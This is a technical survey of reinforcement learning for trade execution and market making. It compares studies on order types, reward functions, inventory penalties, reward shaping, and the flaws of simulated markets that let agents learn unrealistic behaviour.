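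These returns all come from the simulator, with the same settings as in training, so they show that the agent can handle the kinds of change it met in training. The formula's quotes were also for one share each, while the agent could vary its quantities, which may explain some of the gain. The evidence for any gain is weak. If the volatilities that Zimmer and Costa report measure variation between runs, the difference in average return is only about one standard error.

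### Which orders the agent may send

An agent can't learn to use an order it isn't allowed to send. Hafsi and Vittori's agent, for example, can't post a bid and wait for a seller to accept it. When the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $1.53, it has to pay at least $1.53 to buy, however long it has trained, or wait for a narrower spread.

Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, gave their agent much more freedom. It had to sell 20 or 60 lots in 150 seconds, in markets where about 100 to 150 lots changed hands in that time. Every 15 seconds it divided its remaining lots among a market order, limit orders at five prices above the best bid, and a reserve kept out of the book. If the agent already had more lots at a price than the new division allowed, the algorithm cancelled its orders furthest back in the queue. Any lots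 left at the end went into a market order.

The agent observed the quantities in the order book, recent orders and cancellations, the latest price change, and the queue positions of its own orders. The policy network output six numbers, and a transformation turned them into seven fractions that add up to one. Training used a policy-gradient method similar to PPO but without the clipping. It covered 512,000 simulated sales and took 1.5 to 2 hours on a 128-thread machine.

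Cheridito and Weiss built three markets. The first contained only noise traders. The second added tactical traders, which react to imbalances in the order book, and the third added a strategic trader that steadily bought or sold. The table gives the average price per lot relative to the best bid at the start, in ticks (the smallest possible price steps). "Submit and leave" starts by offering everything at the best ask, then waits. TWAP here posts equal limit orders at regular intervals.

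| Market | Lots | Submit and leave | TWAP | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | 20 | 0.52 | −0.06 | 0.61 |
| Noise traders | 60 | −1.09 | −1.40 | −0.72 |
| With tactical traders | 20 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| With tactical traders | 60 | −3.36 | −0.96 | −0.25 |
| With a strategic trader | 20 | −1.64 | −0.36 | 1.13 |
| With a strategic trader | 60 | −2.51 | −1.45 | 0.23 |

A seller that uses only market orders gets the current best bid or less, so it can beat the starting bid only if the price rises. In the first market the price has no tendency to rise, so the gain of 0.61 ticks must come largely from limit orders.

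The agent also learned when to withhold orders. In the second market, a large visible sell order prompts the tactical traders to sell and drives the price down. When the agent had 60 lots to sell, it kept many of them out of the book at the start. In the third market, it sold faster when the strategic trader was selling and waited when that trader was buying. An agent that can only send market orders has no visible orders to hold back, but it can still learn to wait.

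Neither study measures how much the extra order types are worth. Cheridito and Weiss did not test an agent restricted to market orders, and they consider their agent not directly comparable with other learning agents because the states and actions differ. A fair test would train agents with and without the extra order types in the same market. Cheridito and Weiss also trained a separate agent for each market and order size, so no agent had to identify which of the three markets it was in. Greater freedom lengthens training, and an agent that can post and cancel orders could also use them for spoofing.

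### A comparison with the best possible trader

In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) built a simulated market in which they could calculate the best possible strategy. This let them measure how much better an agent could have done, which a comparison with a simple baseline does not show. They based the market on ten US stocks and on investors' holdings between 1982 and 2021. Prices depend on company characteristics and investor sentiment, which both tend to return to their usual levels, so returns are partly predictable. Trading also moves prices, and buying 1 per cent of a company's shares raises their price by about 2.7 per cent.

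In each period, a trader divides its money between one stock and a riskless asset, and its reward is the return over that period. The fraction in the stock can be any number from 0 to 1, so a DQN would have to compare infinitely many actions. Gufler and colleagues instead used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which an actor network outputs a single fraction and a critic network estimates the value of that choice. If a slightly larger fraction would have a higher estimated value, training shifts the actor toward it. Like a DQN, DDPG learns from a memory of past steps. To keep learning stable, it calculates its targets with copies of both networks that update slowly.

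The benchmark is a rational trader who knows exactly how the market generates prices, works out investor sentiment from the current price, and allows for the effect of its own trades, which no real investor could do. The trained traders saw the same data but had to learn everything from experience. The table compares average returns per period, and the trained traders' returns are calculated from the gaps that Gufler and colleagues report. "Traders' wealth" means the traders' combined wealth as a share of the stock's market value.

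| Number of traders | Wealth 1%: trained / benchmark | Wealth 5%: trained / benchmark | Wealth 10%: trained / benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% / 4.6% | 1.3% / 2.9% | 0.0% / 2.2% |
| 2 | 3.5% / 4.5% | 1.6% / 2.4% | 0.9% / 1.8% |
| 5 | 3.3% / 4.4% | 0.1% / 1.9% | −1.8% / 1.2% |

The trained traders adjusted their investments in the right directions. They bought more when expected returns were higher and invested a smaller fraction of their wealth when they were large enough to move the price. When more traders shared the same total wealth, each invested a larger fraction, as in the benchmark. They also made prices less predictable. Without any traders, 86.7 per cent of the variance in price changes was unpredictable. Five large trained traders raised this to about 92 per cent, and five rational ones raised it to about 95 per cent.

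The agents invested the wrong amounts. Large traders did not cut back enough, and groups of five bought too aggressively. Five large traders would have earned more by leaving all their money in the riskless asset. The agents also reacted to irrelevant information. When Gufler and colleagues varied the inputs without changing the expected return, the fraction that a single small trader invested still had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points.

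Gufler and colleagues emphasise one cause, a "learning externality": while the traders train, they try out random positions, which move the prices from which the others are learning. A trader that trained among four rational traders earned up to 2.8 per cent more per period than one that trained among four other learners. But in their breakdown of the three-point gap for five large traders, the noise from the others' exploration accounted for only about one point, while the difficulty of finding a good response to the other traders' settled strategies accounted for 2.9. Weaker competition reduced the gap by 0.9 points, since the other learners left more profit available than rational traders would have.

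The setup may explain part of that difficulty. A trader's choice affects only the current period's return, but the algorithm used a discount factor of 0.99, so the critic's estimate also included a long series of later returns that the choice could not change. A difference of one percentage point is hard to detect in such a large total.

The widest gap appeared in a test where the supply of shares rose for one period and then went back to normal. The extra supply lowers the price, and a trader who knows the drop is temporary will buy. Five large rational traders prevented about 15 per cent of the fall, while five large trained traders made it slightly worse. Gufler and colleagues explain that the trained traders treated the lower price as a sign of weaker demand, which recovers only slowly. Supply had been constant throughout their training, so they had no chance to learn the difference.

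## How the reward is specified, and how it goes wrong

The traders in Gufler and colleagues' market fell short because they learned imperfectly. Their designers knew what to reward, since the task was to earn the highest return in each period. Real trading tasks have several goals, which the designer has to combine into one formula. Reward misspecification occurs when that formula doesn't match what the designer wants, and better training then only improves the agent at the wrong task.

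### The main reward functions

An agent's wealth is *W* = *X* + *QS*, where *X* is its cash, *Q* the number of shares it holds and *S* the mid-price. The simplest reward is the change in wealth over one step:

*r*ₜ = *W*ₜ₊₁ − *W*ₜ

Over an episode these rewards add up to the total profit, so the agent maximises its average profit and ignores risk. It would choose a coin toss that wins $10,202 or loses $10,000 over a certain gain of $100, because the coin toss gains $101 on average. It also has a reason to hold shares whenever it expects the price to rise.

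A reward net of costs subtracts fees, the spread and price impact, so a trade raises the expected reward only if its expected gain exceeds those costs. If the simulator fills orders from an order book and deducts fees from cash, *X* already includes these costs, and subtracting them again would count them twice.

In optimal execution, the usual reward is the negative of the implementation shortfall. If an agent buys 10,000 shares at an average of 100.03 and the price was 100.00 when the order arrived, the shortfall is 10,000 × 0.03 = $300, and the agent scores −300. This encourages the agent to buy at lower prices, but an agent that buys nothing scores 0, which is higher than −300. The reward therefore needs a penalty for unfilled shares, like the one in Hafsi and Vittori's reward.

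Small details of the formula matter. Karpe and colleagues rewarded each purchase with

*λ* (*n*/*N*) (1 − |*P* − *P*₀|/*P*₀)

where *n* is the number of shares bought, *N* the size of the whole order, *P* the price paid, *P*₀ the arrival price and *λ* a constant. The vertical bars remove the sign of the difference, so a buyer who pays 99.97 scores exactly the same as one who pays 100.03. Taken literally, the formula trains the agent to trade near the arrival price and gives it no reason to look for a better one.

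The Sharpe ratio divides the average return by the standard deviation of returns, so it favours steady profits. It describes a whole period, though, while the agent needs a reward at every step. The differential Sharpe ratio measures how much the latest return improves the running ratio. Moody and Saffell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, used it as a training objective alongside profit and the ordinary Sharpe ratio. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, write it as

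*D* = *z* − ½*Az*², with *z* = (*R* − *μ*)/*σ*

Here *R* is the latest return, *μ* and *σ* are running estimates of the average return and its standard deviation, and *A* is the Sharpe ratio before the step. If *A* is 0.1, a return two standard deviations above average scores 1.8, and one two standard deviations below average scores −2.2. Returns below average therefore count for more than returns equally far above it. When the ratio is already high, a very large return can score lower than a moderate one. If *A* is 0.5, a return two standard deviations above average scores 1, but one four standard deviations above scores 0. Abbade and Costa also subtract a penalty whenever the portfolio falls further below its previous peak.

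Tail-risk measures look only at the worst outcomes. Value at risk (VaR) at the 5 per cent level is the loss that only 5 per cent of cases exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in those cases:

CVaR = *E*[*L* | *L* ≥ VaR]

where *L* is the loss. An agent that trains to keep CVaR low gives up some average profit to avoid rare disasters. A single step has no CVaR, so the training program has to estimate it from the results of many episodes.

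Designers can also combine several measures. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025) argue in *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* that a single measure encourages an agent to maximise one aspect of trading at the expense of the rest. They propose a weighted sum of annualised return, downside risk, differential return and the Treynor ratio, which divides return by exposure to movements of the whole market. Their argument is mathematical, and designers still have to choose the four weights.

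### A market maker under different inventory penalties

A market maker is supposed to earn the spread, but a reward based on wealth also pays it for holding shares that rise in price. *Integrating Tick-level Data and Periodical Signal for High-frequency Market Making* (2023) separates the two sources of profit in its reward formula and adds a penalty to discourage the second. The common form of this penalty is

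*r*ₜ = *W*ₜ₊₁ − *W*ₜ − *λ*|*Q*ₜ₊₁|

where *λ* is the charge per step for each share held or owed.

In the small order book at the beginning of the report, a market maker bought at $1.50 and sold at $1.53. Suppose it waits five minutes on average between buying a share and selling it, and expects the price to rise by 0.3 cents a minute in a rising market. These invented figures give the following results, in cents per share.

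| Penalty per minute | Round trip in a calm market | Each minute of holding in a rising market | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | Quote, and hold as many shares as possible when the price is rising |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | The same |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.1 | Quote, but do not hold shares to bet on the price |
| 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.7 | Stop quoting |

At 0.2 cents, every extra share still adds to the score in a rising market, so the penalty does not reduce the agent's bet. A penalty on the square of the inventory works more gradually. If the charge is 0.001*Q*² cents a minute, the net gain of 0.3*Q* − 0.001*Q*² is largest at 150 shares. *IMM* (2023) charges nothing until the inventory passes a set limit, so that the market maker can still profit from clear trends.

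Trained agents do speculate in this way. The market maker in *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (2019) learned to hold shares when the price tended to rise and to short them when it tended to fall. All three penalties in that study reduced its inventory.

Fernández Vicente tested ten penalty strengths in ABIDES, with an unusual formula:

penalty = *a* × min(|*R*|, |*R* × average inventory / threshold|)

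Here *R* is the profit or loss in the current step, *a* is the strength of the penalty, and the threshold is half the number of shares the agent's cash could buy. With $1 million in cash and a share price of $100, the threshold is 5,000 shares. The idea is that a market maker with plenty of cash can afford a larger inventory.

In effect, the penalty makes the agent more averse to losses as its inventory grows, rather than penalizing inventory directly. At or above the threshold, with *a* = 0.2, a profit of 10 scores 8 and a loss of 10 scores −12. A large inventory brings no penalty in a step where the agent breaks even. The average also counts shares owed as negative, so an agent that switches between holding 1,000 shares and owing 1,000 can have an average near zero and almost no penalty. When *a* is above 1, the penalty at the threshold is larger than the profit itself, so with *a* = 100,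 a profit of 10 scores −990.

| Penalty strength *a* | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return (%) | 24.5 | 28.1 | 15.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

As the penalty rose, the agents quoted wider spreads, traded less, and paid more often to get rid of inventory with market orders. They could not stop quoting, because the widest quote available was twice the market spread. But the simulated investors always chose the cheapest market maker, so a wide quote had much the same effect as not quoting.

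The trading sessions lasted two hours, and the agent's only rival market makers set their quotes at random. Returns this large would be unattainable on a real exchange. The result for *a* = 0.2 is also puzzling, since a penalty cannot raise the highest profit available. The agent trained without a penalty must have missed a better policy, either by chance or because the task is harder to learn without one.

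In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Cheridito and Weiss (2026) trained market makers with and without a small linear penalty on inventory. They used three markets, with a limit of either 2 or 20 lots on the agent's orders, and tested each agent on 10,000 episodes. As expected, the penalty lowered both the average profit and its standard deviation in all six comparisons. The effect was largest with the 2-lot limit in a market of noise traders, where the average profit fell from 7.95 to 6.03 and the standard deviation from 8.20 to 2.81. It was much smaller in markets where other traders reacted to the order book. Cheridito and Weiss suggest that a fixed penalty controls inventory poorly in such markets and that the penalty should vary with conditions.

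An agent without a penalty sometimes avoids trading instead of speculating. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026), the unpenalised agent often hardly traded and earned nothing, probably because it quoted prices nobody would accept. An agent penalised for high inventory and low cash earned more. But training lasted only 400 episodes. Episodes also ended early if the agent ran out of cash or sold more shares than it had, so the unpenalised agent may have learned to prevent this by not trading.

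Fernández Vicente also compared four types of reward function on the same task, with the same network and the same available actions.

| Reward | Return | Average inventory (shares) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread income minus hedging costs | −0.5% | 16,569 |
| The same, minus a fixed charge per share held | 1.0% | −32 |
| All profit, with gains from price movements reduced by a tenth | 17.3% | 2,975 |
| All profit, with the threshold penalty at *a* = 0.2 | 28.1% | −183 |
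| All profit, with the threshold penalty at *a* = 1 | 1.7% | −8 |

The comparison favours the threshold penalty because its result could be chosen from several strengths, while each rival had only one. The figure for the first reward is also unreliable, because the thesis gives an average wealth about 17 per cent below the starting value.

The first agent held a huge inventory because its reward included the cost of selling shares through a market order but ignored changes in the value of the shares it kept, so keeping them always looked cheaper than selling. Fernández Vicente concludes that a reward without an inventory term can produce poor and unstable agents. But the agent with *a* = 0 had no inventory penalty either, and it earned 24.5 per cent. Its reward counted the gains and losses on its shares, which the first agent's reward left out.

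### Reward shaping

Rewards in trading often come late. A market maker rewarded only for changes in its cash receives a large negative reward when it buys a share and a large positive one when it sells, perhaps many steps later. Reward shaping adds rewards along the way to speed up learning, but the agent may learn to collect these and neglect the task.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this cannot happen. The designer chooses a potential function *Φ*, which assigns a number to each state, and adds

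*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*)

to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′, where *γ* is the discount factor. Over an episode of *N* steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted total is

*γ*ᴺ*Φ*(*s*ₙ) − *Φ*(*s*₀)

where *s*ₙ is the final state. The agent cannot change the starting state. If *Φ* is zero at the end of every episode, shaping adds the same amount to the total for every policy, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any other change can make a worse policy look best in some environments. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that broke this rule.

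Valuing inventory at the mid-price is an example of potential-based shaping, as Cheridito and Weiss point out. Suppose a market maker buys a share at $1.50 when the mid-price is $1.515, waits while the mid-price rises to $1.52, and then sells at $1.53. If only cash counts, its rewards are −$1.50, 0 and $1.53. If the share is also valued at the mid-price, they are 1.5 cents, 0.5 cents and 1 cent. Both sets add up to 3 cents, but the second measures the agent's progress at each step.

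*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the final term in an episode must not depend on the agent's actions. This condition holds if the market maker has to sell everything before the end, because its final inventory is then zero. If it can keep shares and have them valued at the mid-price, their paper value becomes part of the score. Cheridito and Weiss tried both versions, and agents that could keep some inventory scored 0.3 to 0.6 higher in all six comparisons, at least partly because they avoided the cost of selling it.

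Most trading penalties are not potential-based. When a market maker buys 100 shares, holds them for five minutes and sells them, its inventory returns to zero. With no discounting, a potential based on inventory would add nothing to the reward over the round trip, but a penalty of *λ* per share per minute subtracts 500*λ*. The penalty therefore changes which policy is best. The designer intends this change in order to give up some average profit for less risk, as happened in Cheridito and Weiss's experiment.

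The theorem doesn't cover how easily an agent finds the best policy. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, tested this in a game with a known solution. A broker takes orders from clients, one of whom has private information, and decides how fast to trade in the open market. The best strategy earned 0.13 on average. Agents trained with PPO on a correct reward earned −7.06, although in a simpler version of the game, the same type of network could imitate the best strategy well when shown the right actions.

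Wong and Campajola then added shaping rewards calculated from the exact solution, about as good a potential as a designer could have. The average payoff rose by 1.57, but with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5.00 to 8.14, this could easily be chance. Multiplying every reward by 100 also leaves the best policy unchanged in theory, yet it lowered the payoff in all five training runs, by 29 on average. Bad behaviour in a trading agent therefore doesn't prove that its reward function is bad. Here the likely weak point was the critic, which picked the better of two similar actions in 51.7 per cent of 120 comparisons, little better than guessing.

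### Errors specific to trading

If the reward leaves out trading costs, the agent trades too much. In the small order book, suppose an agent correctly predicts that the mid-price and both best quotes will rise by one cent. A reward calculated at the mid-price gives it one cent for each share it buys, so it repeats the trade as often as it can. But it actually pays $1.53 per share and can sell at only $1.51 after the rise, so it loses two cents on each one.

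A cost estimate that is too simple can have a similar effect. Abbade and Costa trained agents to trade NASDAQ 100 stocks, either with a flat fee of 0.1 per cent or with more realistic costs that grew with the size of the order. Under the flat fee, one untuned agent traded 19 per cent of its portfolio a day and paid $200,000 a day in costs. Under the realistic costs, it traded 1 per cent a day and paid $8,000. Its total return in the test period was 22 per cent with the flat fee and 18 per cent with the realistic costs. These returns are hard to compare because the cost model apparently changed in the test as well as in training. The flat-fee agent might have done much worse if it had paid realistic costs.

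Bonuses for trading carry the same danger. *IMM* adds one because many market makers receive payments from exchanges for the volume they trade. This is reasonable if the bonus matches the real payment. But in a market with a three-cent spread, a bonus of two cents per share traded would give the agent four cents for buying a share and immediately selling it at a three-cent loss. Similarly, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that bonuses given at every step can encourage an agent to prolong an episode.

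Short tests and short training records can hide rare losses. Consider a strategy that gains 1 on 99 per cent of days and loses 150 on the other 1 per cent. Its average result is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51 a day

If the days are independent, the probability of seeing no loss in 50 days is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. In most 50-day samples, therefore, the strategy earns exactly 50 with no variation. The probability of seeing no loss in 250 days, about a year of trading, is still 8 per cent.

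Short episodes can still expose an agent to these losses. An agent that trains on 10,000 separate 50-day episodes, in a simulator that generates such losses, will encounter about 5,000 of them. The error arises when every episode replays the same calm period, or when the loss comes after the episode ends. For example, an agent that sells insurance against a market crash collects the premium immediately. If the episode ends before the insurance expires and the reward ignores the outstanding obligation, the agent appears to have made a safe profit.

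Risk measures help only if the data contain the loss. With the true probabilities, the worst 5 per cent of days consist of the 1 per cent that lose 150 and another 4 per cent that gain 1, so CVaR is (1.5 − 0.04)/0.05 = 29.2. VaR at the same level is a gain of 1, which does not reflect the possible loss. In a sample without a losing day, CVaR does not reflect it either, and the Sharpe ratio is infinite.

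If an agent's reward values its profits at a price it can move, the agent has a reason to move that price. Suppose an agent holds 10,000 shares and buys another 1,000, which pushes the mid-price from $100.00 to $100.05. If it paid $100.04 on average, its reward is $500 on the old shares and $10 on the new ones. It may never collect this profit, because selling all 11,000 shares would push the price down again. The large buyer in Byrd and colleagues' ABIDES experiment profited on paper in the same way.

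In Wong and Campajola's game, this incentive is a term in the formula. The broker's score includes *hQν* − *aν*², where *Q* is its inventory, *ν* its buying speed, *h* the effect of its purchases on the price and *a* the cost of trading. With their values of *h* = 0.001 and *a* = 0.0012, a broker with an inventory of 100 would profit from these two terms alone by buying at any speed up to 83. Their reward also penalises the square of the inventory left at the end. This penalty subtracts 2*Qν*, which is 2,000 times the price effect *hQν*. A designer who removed it to allow larger profits would restore the incentive to push up the price.

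The reward does not include the agent's effects on other traders. If an agent's purchases raise the price by one cent and other people then buy 50,000 shares, those buyers pay $500 more. The sellers receive that $500, so a price change is not always a loss to the market as a whole. The harm is clearer when the agent misleads others about supply and demand, or when market makers withdraw their quotes just as many people need to sell. A strong inventory penalty can encourage such a withdrawal. A designer can penalize a particular kind of harm, for example by lowering the reward when a detector flags orders that look like spoofing, but only if someone has thought of that harm and can measure it.

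### Constraints, several objectives and human preferences

A constraint limits a risk instead of penalising it. The designer might tell the agent to maximise profit without ever holding more than 500 shares. A large enough expected gain can always outweigh a penalty. In the table of invented figures, a charge of 0.4 cents a minute stopped the agent from speculating on a rise of 0.3 cents, but the agent would speculate again if it expected a rise of 0.5 cents. The agent cannot exceed a hard limit, however large the expected gain. Abbade and Costa, for instance, prevented their agents from putting more than 2 per cent of the portfolio into any one stock.

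The agent may still hold 500 shares all day, and those shares become riskier when prices swing more widely. Some algorithms limit the average inventory instead, and raise the penalty during training until the average is low enough. A limit on the average still allows occasional large positions, which worry risk managers most. I would use a hard limit for anything that must never happen and keep the penalty for trade-offs within that limit.

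A second option is to keep the objectives separate. Fernández Vicente trained two networks, one to estimate future profit and the other to estimate the future cost of inventory. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

*wQ*₁ + (1 − *w*)*Q*₂

where *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the two estimates and *w* is the weight on profit. With *w* = 1 the return was 24.0 per cent, and with *w* = 0 it was 0.5 per cent. An operator can see this range and choose a balance, instead of guessing the right penalty before training.

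Fernández Vicente compared this two-network method with two methods that use a single reward, one based on a weighted sum of the same two objectives and the other on the threshold penalty. Across all three methods, 15 results were undominated, meaning that no other result had both a higher profit and a smaller inventory. The two-network method produced seven of them, the weighted sum six and the threshold penalty two. Fernández Vicente also measured how much of the range between profit and low inventory each method covers. The table in the thesis gives 9.62 for the two networks and 8.46 for the weighted sum, but the text gives 9.71 and 9.56, which are nearly equal. The evidence that separate networks work better than a weighted sum is therefore weak.

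The method also has a theoretical problem, because each network is trained to make estimates as if later decisions will serve its own objective alone, while the agent actually follows a compromise between objectives. In principle, the method could let an operator change *w* after training, but Fernández Vicente trained separate agents for each weight.

A third approach is to learn the reward from people. Reviewers choose between pairs of trading records, a model learns to score the preferred records higher, and the agent trains on those scores. This could capture judgements that are hard to write as a formula, such as when a market maker should keep quoting in a falling market. But human choices leave the underlying reward partly ambiguous, a problem that *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) analyses mathematically. Two reward functions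 can fit all the reviewers' answers and still give different scores in situations the reviewers never saw. Reviewers can also judge only what a record contains. About 61 per cent of 50-day records of the strategy that occasionally loses 150 would show a profit every day, and reviewers would probably prefer those to the records of a sound strategy with ordinary losses.

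## Where simulated markets depart from real ones

A reward function that matches the designer's aims can still train a bad trader, because the reward is calculated from the simulator's prices and fills. If the simulator sets the cost of a large order too low, or fills a limit order that would have waited in a real queue, the agent earns a reward it could not earn on an exchange, and training reinforces the behaviour that earned it.

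### No price impact

When a simulator replays snapshots of the order book, the agent's orders do not change the recorded prices, so the agent learns that it can trade as much as it likes without moving the market. It also cannot learn how other traders respond. However, its inventory still carries over from one step to the next, so an agent with a deadline has to plan ahead, as the one trained by Nevmyvaka and colleagues did. Amrouni and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that reinforcement learning is unnecessary in such a simulator because the agent's actions do not affect its environment.

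Many simulators add a flat fee, often 10 basis points of the value traded. The rate is the same for 100 shares as for a million, so the fee discourages frequent trading but not large orders. Abbade and Costa replaced it with a formula based on the Almgren–Chriss model. An order for *x* shares at price *P* costs

*xP* [*ε* + (*α*/2 + *β*) *σx*/*V*]

where *σ* is the stock's daily volatility, *V* its average daily volume, and *ε* half the spread, set to 5 basis points by default. The constants *α* and *β* control permanent and temporary impact. The order also shifts the price by *ασ*(*x*/*V*)*P*, and half of this shift fades within five trading days. The shift is proportional to the size of the order, so the impact part of the total cost grows with its square.

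The formula gives higher costs than the flat fee for large orders and lower costs for small ones. Suppose that *α* and *β* are both 1 (invented values), and that 10 million shares a day trade at $100 with a volatility of 2 per cent. An order for a million shares costs $100,000 under the flat fee and $350,000 under the formula. An order for 10,000 shares costs $1,000 under the flat fee and $530 under the formula.

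Abbade and Costa trained five algorithms on daily data for NASDAQ 100 stocks and tested them on later data. The algorithms were PPO, DDPG, A2C (a policy-gradient method without PPO's clipping), TD3 (a version of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate), and SAC (which gives the policy a bonus for staying partly random). The three tasks were trading shares without borrowing, trading on margin (with borrowed money and short positions), and setting portfolio weights. They did not use TD3 in the margin task. The table gives total returns in the test period, with tuned settings for stock trading.

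| Task | Algorithm | Flat fee | Impact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading | PPO | 34% | 25% |
| Stock trading | TD3 | 24% | 30% |
| Margin trading | PPO | 15% | 9% |
| Margin trading | A2C | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Portfolio | TD3 | 26% | 32% |
| Portfolio | PPO | 31% | 28% |
| Portfolio | SAC | 30% | 29% |
| Portfolio | DDPG | 28% | 27% |
| Portfolio | A2C | about 30% | about 30% |

In stock trading, DDPG also did slightly better under the formula, while A2C and SAC did slightly worse. In margin trading, DDPG went from losing 11 per cent a year to gaining 2 per cent, while SAC's annual loss grew from 3 to 7 per cent. A fund holding equal amounts of the NASDAQ 100 stocks returned 19 per cent, more than any of the margin agents.

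The cost model clearly affected the results, but not in a consistent direction. Each combination of algorithm, settings and cost model apparently had only one backtest, so differences of a few points could be luck. A more direct test would be to train agents under the flat fee and then charge them the realistic costs.

The sharp fall in daily turnover described earlier, from 19 to 1 per cent, came from an untuned TD3 agent in stock trading. Turnover fell much less for the tuned agents, from 1.3 to 1.1 per cent a day for PPO and from 4 to 3 per cent for TD3. In the portfolio task, tuned TD3 traded more under the formula, 1.77 per cent a day against 1.51, yet its costs fell by about 15 per cent, probably because small orders cost less under the formula. This probably also explains most of PPO's saving in stock trading, where costs fell by 55 per cent but turnover by only about 15 per cent.

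Realistic trading costs alone did not prevent overtrading. Untuned PPO's daily turnover on the training data rose from 2.2 to 7.9 per cent during training, even with the impact formula. With tuned settings, it rose from 0.54 to 1.47 per cent.

### Impact without a reaction

In some simulators, the agent's order uses up offers in the book, but the other traders don't react. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) studies this error in a queue-reactive model, which draws the next order at random with probabilities that depend on the current book. The paper estimates these probabilities from two years of data on Pfizer and three other US stocks.

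In one simulation of a large purchase split over ten minutes, the price rose in proportion to the quantity bought and then stayed at its peak. In real markets, the price rises less than proportionally and partly falls back afterwards. An agent trained in this simulation learns that its purchases permanently raise the value of its holdings, and that the price will not fall back if it pauses.

Noble and colleagues corrected this by adding a memory of recent trades:

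*φ* = Σ *G*(age of trade) × (±√size)

In *φ*, purchases count as positive and sales as negative, and the weight *G* shrinks as a trade gets older. After net buying, the model multiplies the weight on sell trades by *e*^(*mφ*), with *m* = 0.036. Five very recent purchases of four units each give *φ* ≈ 10, which raises the weight on sell trades by 43 per cent. Noble and colleagues chose *m* to make the price follow a theoretical curve, so the realistic shape is an assumption of the model.

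They then tested two fixed strategies. The first traded on a price forecast. Without the correction, its profit kept growing as they raised its position limit, but with the correction, profit levelled off or fell beyond a certain limit. The second bought or sold whenever the order book was very unbalanced. It earned less when its own trades counted towards *φ*, and the gap widened with the size of the position. A learning agent in the uncorrected market would have a strong incentive to choose the largest position available.

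### Easy fills and missing latency

A market maker earns the spread only if other traders fill its limit orders, and simulators often fill them too easily. The simplest ones ignore the queue and fill the agent's order whenever anyone trades at its price, even if thousands of shares were ahead of it. Others fill orders at random, regardless of where the price is heading.

*The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill* (DeLise, 2024) explains why a limit order is more likely to fill when the price moves against it. Suppose the best bid is $100.00, the best ask is $100.01, and the agent has an order to buy at $100.00. If both quotes fall by a cent, sellers are now offering at $100.00, so the agent's order must trade. If the quotes rise instead, the order may never fill.

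In this example, measured at the new mid-price, an agent that buys at $100.00 is down half a cent per share if the quotes then fall and up 1.5 cents if they rise. If fills were unrelated to the next price change, half would come before a fall, and the agent would gain half a cent per share on average. It breaks even when 75 per cent of its fills come before a fall.

Lalor and Swishchuk counted these adverse fills for a simple strategy in four futures contracts (*Market Simulation under Adverse Selection*, 2024). They used a professional simulator that gives each order an imaginary place in the queue and fills it once enough real volume has traded at the order's price.

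| Contract | Fills in one day | Adverse fills |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 941 | 82% |
| Nasdaq 100 | 1,929 | 66% |
| Crude oil | 625 | 83% |
| Ten-year US Treasury note | 224 | 89% |

Three of the four contracts are above the 75 per cent break-even point. These percentages are rough because the strategy made no attempt to avoid bad fills, each contract had only one day of data, and the fills were simulated, but they are far from 50 per cent. DeLise reports that strategies that looked profitable with random fills lost money in simulations with real data and more realistic fills. An agent trained with random fills would learn to keep quoting at the best prices to collect a spread that it mostly would not earn in a real market.

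Market orders can fail too, because someone faster may take the shares first. Noble and colleagues found that the time between events in their data was most often about 29 microseconds, which they interpret as the time the fastest traders need to receive an update and get an order back to the exchange. About a quarter of events followed the previous one in less time than that, too quickly to be a response to it. Some were coincidences, but many probably came from traders racing to act on the same signal. Noble and colleagues cite an earlier study by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, which found about one such race per minute in each stock and attributed roughly 20 per cent of trading volume to these races.

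In a simulator without latency, the agent wins every race to place an order. It therefore learns to trade on obvious signals, such as a very unbalanced order book, even though these attract the most competition in real markets. When Noble and colleagues tested the imbalance strategy, they cancelled the agent's order if the next market event came before the order could have arrived. The rule is crude because public data show only the winners of each race. The problem matters less for an agent that trades every 30 seconds and does not depend on being first.

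### Fixed counterparties and missing shocks

The momentum traders in ABIDES keep following their fixed rule however much money they lose. A learning agent can therefore find a way to profit from them and repeat it indefinitely, even by moving the price to trigger their orders. Real traders would change their strategy or run out of money.

In the flash-sale experiment by Yao and colleagues, the price recovered fully only when the other traders had stopped learning. An agent trained among traders that have stopped learning would underestimate the lasting effect of its own selling on the price.

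In *Get Real*, Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2019) give another reason why simulated traders need to adapt. Real traders respond to one another's orders, so orders tend to cluster, and simulated traders with fixed rules do not reproduce this clustering well.

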